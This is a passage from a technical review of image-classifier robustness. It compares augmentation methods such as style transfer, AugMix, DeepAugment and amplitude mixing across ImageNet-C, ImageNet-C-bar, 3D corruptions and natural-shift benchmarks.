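| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

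Training on edge maps produced a strong shape bias but did not improve robustness. The most robust network had a fairly weak shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles improve robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

Unequal loss weights weaken the edge-map comparison. In the second stage, edge maps had only 1% of the weight of photographs, because a higher weight lowered clean accuracy, while repainted photographs had full weight. This difference can't explain the fifth row, where the second stage also used repainted photographs at full weight. The fifth-row network chose shape almost twice as often as the network trained only on repainted and ordinary photographs, but was six points less accurate on corrupted images. The same ordering held with 200 classes, where the fifth-row network's accuracy was 47.7% and the other's was 52.4%.

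Repainting photographs in the style of other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using the styles of paintings. The benefit seemed to depend on the images varying widely yet still looking somewhat natural. Siedel and colleagues used both repainting and generated images to set their 2025 record on CIFAR-100-C.

Mummadi and colleagues then tested whether a standard network lacks robust features or gives them too little weight. They froze all its parameters except the scale and offset in its normalisation layers, which they trained on one corruption at a time. These parameters set how strongly each feature counts. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83% on speckle noise and from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur. The standard network had therefore already learned features that remain useful under these corruptions. Because the adjustment was trained on the tested corruption itself, it helps explain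 what the network has learned but is not a defence against unknown changes.

### Changing style without a painter network

Style transfer requires a separate network and a collection of paintings. Two cheaper methods borrow the style of another training image.

The first works on the Fourier transform. The phases of an image's waves fix where edges and objects lie, while the amplitudes carry much of its contrast, colour and texture. One can therefore keep the phase P of image x and mix its amplitude A with that of another image x′:

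$$\hat x=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\big[(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x')\big]\,e^{\,\mathrm{i}P(x)}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If a wave has amplitude 10 in a photograph of a horse and 4 in a cartoon of a house, then λ = 0.5 gives it amplitude 7. The wave's position stays the same, so the horse remains recognisable and keeps its label. At λ = 1, the two images swap amplitudes. The survey *Domain Generalization Through Data Augmentation* (2025) describes two such methods, FACT and CIRL, for making networks rely on phase. A third, VIPAug, disturbs the phase as well.

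Amplitude mixing can reduce accuracy on clean images. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Vaish and colleagues, an amplitude-mixing method called APR-SP lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.7 but also lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 71.9%. Adding random waves to the training improved the mCE to 66.7 and clean accuracy to 74.4%.

MixStyle changes style inside the network that is being trained. An early layer turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that show where each pattern occurs. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each map capture much of the image's style. MixStyle standardises the maps of one image, then gives them a mixture of its own statistics and those of another:

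$$\hat z=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\mu_{\text{mix}}.$$

The mixed statistics are weighted averages, for example $\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\mu(z)+(1-\lambda)\mu(z')$. Suppose one map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the other image's map has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and λ is 0.5. The mixed mean is then 4 and the mixed standard deviation is 2. A value of 3 in the first map, one standard deviation above its mean, becomes 4 + 2 = 6. This changes the map's overall level and contrast but keeps its spatial pattern.

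Mummadi and colleagues compared style blending, an earlier method of this type, with their own method, which draws the new mean and standard deviation at random instead of borrowing them. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape. Style blending raised this number to 82, and random statistics raised it to 86. Both methods reduced reliance on texture, but given the edge-map results, this alone does not make a network robust to corruption.

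The 2025 survey describes two related methods that extend the idea. DSU draws statistics from a normal distribution, and ALOFT disturbs low frequencies in the feature maps so that the network relies more on structure. According to the survey, such methods can imitate more kinds of change than image edits can, but they often require changes to the network's architecture.

### DeepAugment: distorting images with a damaged network

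DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues, produces distortions that nobody designed individually. It starts with a network that takes an image and returns a similar one. One of the two they used compresses and restores pictures, and the other sharpens small ones. The program damages this network while an image is passing through it:

1. It alters some of the network's weights, for example by setting them to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. It repeats this with fresh changes after every 20 images or so.
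2. As each image passes through, it also disturbs the signals between layers, for example by flipping them or reversing some of their signs.
3. It saves the output with the original label.

The outputs show the same objects with odd colours, smears, grain and repeated patterns. Each of the two networks processes the whole training set once, and the classifier trains on the originals and both distorted copies. The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column, and the last three are corruption errors relative to AlexNet.

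| Training | Clean error | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 66 | 71 |
| Repainting | 25.4% | 69.3 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 67 | 65 | 57 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 46 | 54 | 48 |

DeepAugment improved the score on all 15 corruptions and slightly lowered clean error. It did as well on Gaussian noise as training with speckle noise, and it also helped on fog, where speckle noise had not. Adding AugMix lowered the mCE by almost seven more points. The two methods seem to complement each other, since AugMix is stronger on motion and zoom blur and DeepAugment is stronger on noise. With both methods, clean error was slightly higher than with standard training.

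Hendrycks and colleagues regard DeepAugment's distortions as separate from the tested corruptions. The program doesn't apply any of those corruptions directly, but a damaged network can produce similar effects. The large gain on noise suggests that some outputs are grainy. The error on pixelated images fell from 77 to 46 with only the sharpening network, and to 63 with only the compression network. The sharpening network normally turns coarse images into fine ones, so its larger gain also hints that some of its distortions resemble pixelation.

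A larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached an mCE of 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix. When pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs instead of using these augmentations, the same network scored 51.7, though its clean error was lower (17.8% against 20.1%). These networks date from 2020, but their scores are still fairly competitive. The ResNet-50's 53.6 equals the score Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 for the newer ConvNeXt-base with a modern training recipe.

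DeepAugment's benefit on ImageNet-R evidently did not depend on anything its two image networks had learned. A variant called Noise2Net passes images through a small network with new random weights for every batch. Its error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for DeepAugment.

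## Do augmentations only fit the corruptions of one benchmark?

Many augmentations produce images that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, even when those corruptions are left out of training. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to other corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* tested this by building a second benchmark from corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. Every augmentation tested lost part of its advantage on the second benchmark. Patch Gaussian lost most of it, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half.

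### Shifted copies that look like motion blur

Mintun and colleagues began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they trained several networks, each on a single type of simple edit. They applied the edit to each image at several random strengths and blended the results, as AugMix does. Training on geometric edits helped against motion blur, which none of the networks had seen in training, but training on colour edits did not.

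The overlaid copies explain the difference. Suppose a photograph contains a small white dot, and the program averages three copies shifted sideways by 0, 2 and 4 pixels. The dot becomes a faint streak, much like one from a moving camera. The training set can therefore still contain images that look blurred, even after motion blur is removed from the list of edits.

### Minimal sample distance

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each edit or corruption t by its average effect on a network's features:

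$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the last hidden layer's output for image x in a network trained with only the default augmentation. Two transformations count as similar if their values of f are close.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations. One could average them and measure how far this average lies from the average of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues instead draw a large sample A of transformations from the scheme and use only the one nearest to the corruption. They call the result the minimal sample distance:

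$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where c stands for random versions of the corruption.

Suppose the features are a single number and the corruption lies at 10. One augmentation scheme produces 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 10 once. Its average is 0.1, which is 9.9 away from the corruption, but its minimal sample distance is 0. A second scheme always produces 6, so both distances are 4. The second scheme is therefore closer to the corruption when measured by its average, but the first is closer when measured by minimal sample distance.

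An experiment suggests that the distance to the nearest training sample predicts error better than the distance between averages. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the training and test averages grew steadily, but the error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples, which means a few similar images are enough. A varied augmentation scheme can also produce samples near many different corruptions, although its average cannot be near all of them.

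### How well distance predicts error

In a larger test, Mintun and colleagues formed every subset of nine of AugMix's simple edits, five geometric and four colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained with each scheme, measured the error on CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the minimal sample distance from 100,000 sampled transformations.

They compared distance and error using the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the schemes in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. It exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Brightness may vary too much between photographs for the features to represent it well.

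Solarising, which inverts some pixel values, makes an augmentation scheme more similar to impulse noise because both add bright pixels to the picture. A less obvious resemblance is between Patch Gaussian and glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so acts rather like noise.

A correlation across subsets could partly reflect variety, since a scheme with more edits is more likely to produce images similar to any given corruption. To avoid this problem, Mintun and colleagues also compared equally large sets of AugMix transformations. About 1,000 random ones were enough to match ordinary AugMix training, which draws about five million. When they chose the transformations closest to CIFAR-10-C, about 100 were enough to beat AugMix, though only by around one percentage point. Choosing the least similar ones lowered performance by about five points. Whether similar images appear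 in training seems to matter much more than how often they appear.

### Building ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains much of the gain, augmentations should do worse on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this prediction:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable.
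2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each at five strengths. In every set, the standard network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each new corruption lay from the nearest one in ImageNet-C, this time comparing averages.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance.

Without the limit on difficulty, the search would probably have chosen the most destructive corruptions, and a higher error would not have been evidence about similarity. The procedure was also fixed before the results for any augmentation were examined. The chosen corruptions include checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, regular waves, sparkles and several kinds of cloud-like noise.

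The table gives plain error rates for a ResNet-50. The gains are reductions in error compared with standard training, in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainting | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
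| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise (ANT) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost level on ImageNet-C, but on the new set AugMix led by more than four points. Patch Gaussian adds only noise, so it resembles fewer kinds of corruption. Repainting lost two thirds of its gain even though its images don't look like any of the tested corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps against fine-grained disturbances, which are rarer in ImageNet-C-bar. (The last three rows come from networks that other researchers had trained with different settings.)

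The new set could still be harder for robust networks in general, so Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a newer design. Three of them did better on the new set, including a small vision transformer whose error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. One network's error hardly changed, and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs got worse, with its error rising from 38.1% to 39.2%. The consistent drop in performance therefore seems specific to the networks that relied on augmentation.

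### An average over ten corruptions can mislead

The remaining gains are uneven. All the augmentations helped considerably against "blue noise", but none helped much against "inverse sparkles", where even DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

When Mintun and colleagues left out blue noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment (57.3% error) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) lost almost all their advantage over the standard network (57.4%). AugMix did somewhat better, at 54.3%. The individual results for DeepAugment with AugMix on the same eight corruptions average 49.8%. About half of that improvement over the standard network comes from a single corruption, a regular wave pattern on which the error fell from 79.0% to 48.0%.

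Blue noise may not belong in ImageNet-C-bar's set of dissimilar corruptions, because it is conceptually close to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure failed here, perhaps because one type of noise adds dark pixels and the other adds bright ones. ImageNet-C-bar may therefore slightly overstate how well augmentations handle new corruptions.

The results are still somewhat encouraging, since DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on eight of the ten corruptions and all seven augmentations beat standard training on average. Varied schemes have an advantage over ones that repeat a single disturbance because they are more likely to include an edit that resembles an unknown corruption, and adding dissimilar edits does little harm as long as similar ones remain.

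### Holding out types of corruption

Mintun and colleagues compare robustness to corruption with an ordinary learning problem, in which an augmentation's edits are the training examples and the types of corruption are the test examples. Both datasets are tiny, with perhaps ten edits for training and 15 corruptions for testing. Anyone who adjusts an augmentation until its ImageNet-C score improves is adjusting it to the test. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose using one group of corruption types for development and a dissimilar group for the final test.

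Holding out some corruptions for testing is not enough if they resemble the ones used in training. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from "teacher" networks to "student" networks, trains the teachers to handle the 15 standard corruptions and tests the students on ImageNet-C's four extra ones: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Each extra comes from the same broad category as some of the 15, so this mainly tests transfer between related corruptions. Mintun and colleagues had warned that the extras were too similar to the standard corruptions to serve as a separate group. Holding out corruptions is even harder for models trained on web images, which may contain almost anything, and the newer LAION-C benchmark addresses that problem.

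### 3D Common Corruptions

ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore depth. Its motion blur, for example, smears near and distant objects equally. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces 20 corruptions, most of which take the scene's geometry into account. Distant objects blur less when the camera moves, the camera can focus on the foreground or background, and new light sources cast shadows.

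Their fog becomes denser with distance. If R is a pixel's original brightness, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance to the object, the new brightness is

$$I=R\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},$$

where β sets the fog's thickness. Take an object of brightness 100, fog of brightness 200 and β = 0.05 per metre. At 10 metres, 61% of the object's light gets through and the pixel's brightness is 139. At 50 metres, only 8% gets through and the brightness is 192, so the object has almost vanished.

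Since ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, Kar and colleagues estimated depth with a neural network to create ImageNet-3DCC. The results broadly resembled those on ImageNet-C, but some advantages shrank. ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

Kar and colleagues measured the transfer more precisely on another task, predicting which way each visible surface faces. Training on the flat corruptions reduced error on those corruptions from 6.43 to 5.78, but on the 3D ones only from 6.13 to 5.94. Adding 3D blur and lighting to the training lowered error on the 3D corruptions to 5.42. It also reduced error from 6.50 to 4.94 on focus effects produced with commercial image software. On ordinary photographs from outside the training set, error rose slightly, from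 23.7 to 24.7 degrees, but this measurement is unreliable because few surfaces have known orientations.

The 3D corruptions have since spread to other tasks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), for instance, includes them in tests of object detection.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

PRIME, from 2021, fits the pattern that Mintun and colleagues found. Its images are closer to the ImageNet-C corruptions than AugMix's are, and Modas and colleagues found that it beat AugMix by 6.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C but by 3.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Recent comparisons fit the pattern less clearly.

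The table gives mean corruption errors for a ResNet-50, where lower is better. The AutoAugment and CutMix results come from *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the comparison by Yang and colleagues discussed earlier. Largely the same team wrote both papers. Except with the modern recipe, the networks trained for 90 passes over the training data.

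| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AutoAugment | 73.2 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| CutMix | 76.9 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |

TrivialAugment's gain shrinks from 6.4 points on ImageNet-C to 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, as expected from the earlier results. Mixup's gain grows from 5.0 to 8.0 points, and AugMix's also grows slightly. CutMix helps on ImageNet-C-bar and slightly on the 3D set, but not on ImageNet-C. The modern recipe improves each of the three scores by more than ten points.

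In 2025, Siedel and colleagues found the same reversal on small images. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better. Random Erasing, like Cutout, blanks out part of each training image.

| Training | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Tiny ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.1% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Random Erasing | 48.8% | 52.3% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| Mixup + CutMix | 53.0% | 58.1% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
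| AugMix | 63.0% | 58.3% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.0% | 58.6% | 39.6% | 37.4% |

On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix leads Mixup with CutMix by ten points, but on the dissimilar corruptions they score about the same. On Tiny ImageNet the order reverses, possibly because checkerboards and sparkles cover parts of the picture, much as Random Erasing and CutMix do in training. No one has tested this explanation, but if it is right, scores on ImageNet-C-bar also depend on whether an augmentation happens to resemble its corruptions. The benchmark is useful as a second test, but it isn't a neutral measure of robustness to anything new.

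Methods that change the network instead of the images can also fit the corruptions of only one benchmark. One of the 2026 methods resets a network's early layers to their state from earlier in training. Adding it to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score from 71.7 to 68.9 but worsened the ImageNet-C-bar score from 74.0 to 75.1.

Some of the dissimilar corruptions remain very hard. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small vision transformers that save computation by processing fewer pieces of each image scored below 20% on inverse sparkles at the highest strength, compared with 60% to 67% on brown noise at the same strength.

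Mintun and colleagues expect robustness to a simulated corruption to carry over to real conditions that look similar, but probably not to others, though they did not test natural shifts. They suggest this could explain why earlier studies, which used different simulated and real images, disagreed about whether robustness carries over.

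## Do gains on simulated corruptions carry over to natural shift?

Gains on simulated corruptions sometimes carry over, mostly to natural shifts that change an image's texture or fine detail. In 2020 two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions about this, though their results are easier to reconcile. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to simulated corruptions barely predicted robustness to natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues, who collected ImageNet-R, responded to an early version of that work with new test sets, and augmentation clearly helped on some of them. Both teams tested networks that are now outdated.

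### A test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to make them robust, such as augmentation, adversarial training or a changed architecture. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from two video collections.

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Among models other than the standard ones, the correlation r between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), so robustness to corruptions accounted for only about 6% of the variation. For ObjectNet, r was −0.01. The correlation was stronger for single frames from the two video collections, at 0.61 and 0.52.

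The table shows some of the models. Accuracy on corruptions is an average over the team's own list of 38, some of which are slightly different versions of the same corruption.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
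| ResNeXt-101, standard | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment + AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram photographs | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.6 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corruptions by about 16 points on both networks, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one point. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so chance alone can move a model's accuracy by about half a point. Pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs helped more on ImageNetV2 than DeepAugment with AugMix did, though it helped less on corruptions.

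Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help consistently. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Adding more images of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to be enough to improve effective robustness.

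They also looked for single corruptions that might predict natural robustness better than the average does. Robustness to brightness changes correlated most strongly with robustness on ImageNetV2, with r = 0.56 in one version of the test. But a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3, almost the same as the −0.4 of a comparable network trained without them. Robustness to brightness changes may therefore accompany robustness on ImageNetV2 without causing it.

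### Renditions and blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues built test sets in which they knew more about what had changed. Besides ImageNet-R, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for "blurry" together with the name of an ImageNet class. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, with the rate for simulated blur averaged over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
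|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Repainting | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Pretraining on 14 million images | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 7 points on the blurry photographs. The combination slightly raised clean error, so higher clean accuracy can't explain these gains. Pretraining on more ImageNet-style photographs helped on the blurry photographs but hardly at all on ImageNet-R.

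The gain on real blur was only about a third of the 20-point gain on simulated blur. The methods ranked similarly on both, although 1,000 photographs are too few to separate AugMix from DeepAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a good stand-in for real corruptions in general. The blurry photographs support this only for blur, which is a fairly easy case because ImageNet-C simulates it in four ways.

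Even when trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the network still misclassified 53.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 8.0% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes.

### Storefronts, clothing and ImageNet-A

Augmentation helped little on three other test sets. In the first, a network has to sort Google Street View images of storefronts into 20 types of business, such as bakery or pharmacy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each version of this test set changed only the camera, the year or the country. The last column is the error in France minus the error under unchanged conditions.

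| Training | Unchanged conditions | Older camera | Year 2017 | France | Increase in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% | 29.5 |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% | 28.8 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% | 28.9 |
| Repainting | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% | 29.4 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 28.6 |

On the storefront tests, a different camera or year raised the standard network's error by about one point or less, so augmentation had little to fix. In France the error roughly doubled with every method. French buildings and shopfronts look different from North American ones, and none of the augmentations imitates that difference. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points, but it also lowered the error by about half that much under unchanged conditions. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R,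 raised the error on all the storefront tests.

The second set contains photographs of clothing. Eight test sets each change one thing: the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Scores are mean average precision (higher is better). AugMix raised the score from 77.6 to 80.4 under unchanged conditions and from 55.1 to 57.3 on average over the eight shifts, so its gain was no larger under shift. The other augmentations followed much the same pattern.

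Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Random Erasing here, because it imitates occluded clothing. On heavily occluded clothing, it raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, but repainting, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. Repainting also did better on unchanged data, so general accuracy may have mattered more than similarity to the shift.

The third set, ImageNet-A, contains unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A standard ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of them correctly, and DeepAugment with AugMix raised this only to 3.9%. These figures are hard to interpret because the selection pushes the accuracy of any network of similar ability close to zero. Taori and colleagues found that, above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The larger ResNeXt-101 provides better evidence because it started at 10.2%. DeepAugment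 with AugMix raised its accuracy to 11.5%, while pretraining on Instagram photographs raised it to 45.4%.

### How far the two teams agree

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to the later version of their study and confirmed the gain. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 points with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure is close to the 10.7-point fall in error that Hendrycks and colleagues reported, so almost none of that improvement comes from higher clean accuracy. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

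The correlation between performance on corruptions and on ImageNet-R also depends on which models are compared. It was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those whose robustness intervention was neither adversarial training nor extra data. ImageNet-C therefore seems a reasonable guide to which augmentations will help on ImageNet-R, but a poor one for comparing augmentation with other approaches.

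The video results include a similar exception. On single frames from YouTube videos, a ResNet-50 trained on images with JPEG compression gained 6.3 points of accuracy, and its effective robustness was 5.4 points. Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy by 4.0 points. Taori and colleagues did not determine why. Online video is heavily compressed, so the JPEG training images may have resembled the test frames.

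The two teams' measurements conflict less than their summaries do. Taori and colleagues stressed that most interventions failed on most of the natural shifts they tested, while Hendrycks and colleagues stressed that some worked on previously untested shifts. Neither team found a method that helped on every shift.

### Is texture the explanation?

Hendrycks and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that varied augmentation makes a network rely less on texture. This should help when texture or local detail changes, but not when the buildings, the viewpoint or the shape of an object changes. The results on renditions, blur, storefronts and clothing all fit this explanation, but it came after those results and needs a separate test.

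*OOD-CV* (2021) sorts natural test images by what is new about them: the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or the weather. Augmentation helped with new textures, surroundings and weather, but slightly reduced performance on new shapes and poses. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) reports the same pattern in tests of repainting, AugMix and PixMix. AugMix helped most overall in both object classification and pose estimation.

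Augmentation can improve accuracy under one kind of change and still leave it well below accuracy on ordinary images. In the 2021 tests, a classifier trained on repainted images scored 86.4% on ordinary images and 78.9% on new textures, but only 73.6% in new weather, barely above its 72.8% on new shapes.

The gain on ImageNet-R can't be attributed to texture with certainty, because its pictures also differ strongly from photographs in shape and perspective, according to *CNS-Bench* (2025). A cartoon cat, for example, may have a huge head as well as flat colours.

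*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) tested networks on real changes in the environment and the camera's sensor. AugMix and DeepAugment considerably improved robustness to ImageNet-C's simulated corruptions but reduced performance under the real changes, even though these alter an object's appearance and not its shape, so augmentation should have helped. Replacing half of the training images in the final stage with examples of the real changes helped consistently.

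Augmentation evidently does not help with every change in appearance. The augmented images may also have to resemble images that have undergone the particular change, as they do with simulated corruptions. Mintun and colleagues' similarity measure could test this, but they applied it only to simulated corruptions.

### Augmentation under three kinds of shift

Wiles and colleagues offer a more general account. They describe each image by a list of attributes y, one of which is the label. For a tumour slide, the attributes might be "cancer" and "hospital 3". The distribution of the data then splits into two factors:

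$$p(x,y)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The first factor gives how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second gives what images with those attributes look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only the first. They study three cases:

- Two attributes go together in training but not in use, for example if most of the cancer slides come from one hospital.
- Some values are rare in training, for example if one hospital supplied only a handful of slides.
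- Some values are missing from training altogether, as when a model meets a new hospital.

On this account, augmentation helps if its images resemble those the second factor would produce for the rare or missing combinations. For example, making a slide from hospital 3 look convincingly like one from hospital 5 fills a gap in the training data. If an edit doesn't imitate any attribute that varies in use, it may waste the network's capacity or teach the network to ignore something useful.

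The comparison of the three cases covered more than 85,000 models trained with 19 methods. Four of the six datasets show simple objects under controlled conditions, and the other two contain tumour slides and wildlife photographs. The standard ImageNet augmentations generally helped in all three cases. AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix (tested without its consistency loss) helped less consistently, and such hand-designed augmentations did poorly when the training set was small.

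Tests of RandAugment's individual edits show why a fixed list can't suit every dataset. When some attribute values were missing from the training data, no edit brought a large gain on every dataset. Colour changes improved performance on most of them but harmed it on the tumour slides. Inverting the colours helped on two of the sets of simple objects but hurt on two others and on the wildlife photographs.

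The methods that worked best also differed between the two natural datasets. For tumour slides from new hospitals, the best results came from augmentation or from DANN, which trains the network to produce features that don't reveal which domain an image came from. For wildlife photographs from new places, changing the architecture worked best. Pretraining on ImageNet was often the best method on the simple objects, but it wasn't the best on either natural dataset.

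Wiles and colleagues advise using augmentations that imitate some of the real variation in the data, but they say that choosing them without trying every combination is an unsolved problem. Their account therefore explains results better than it predicts them. It also does not cover shifts that change the second factor, such as when the same disease starts to look different.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

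Newer studies have returned to whether simulated tests can stand in for real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The team tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at medium strength, and on real driving scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

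The average score on simulated corruptions correlated well with the score on the real scenes, at r = 0.76. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

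Agnihotri and colleagues take the high average as evidence that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting real images. But they compared raw scores instead of effective robustness, and a better segmentation model is likely to score higher on both tests. The study also compares different models, so it doesn't show that an augmentation which raises the simulated score will raise the real one.

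*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which compares ways of training vision transformers, found that the models ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. However, some of the methods were trained only once, and the study was not about augmentation. Other training choices can also easily change the score on simulated corruptions. Completing the training schedule, instead of stopping after 145 passes through the data, raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 64.5% to 70.7%.

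## Why can augmentation protect against untried changes, and when does it do harm?

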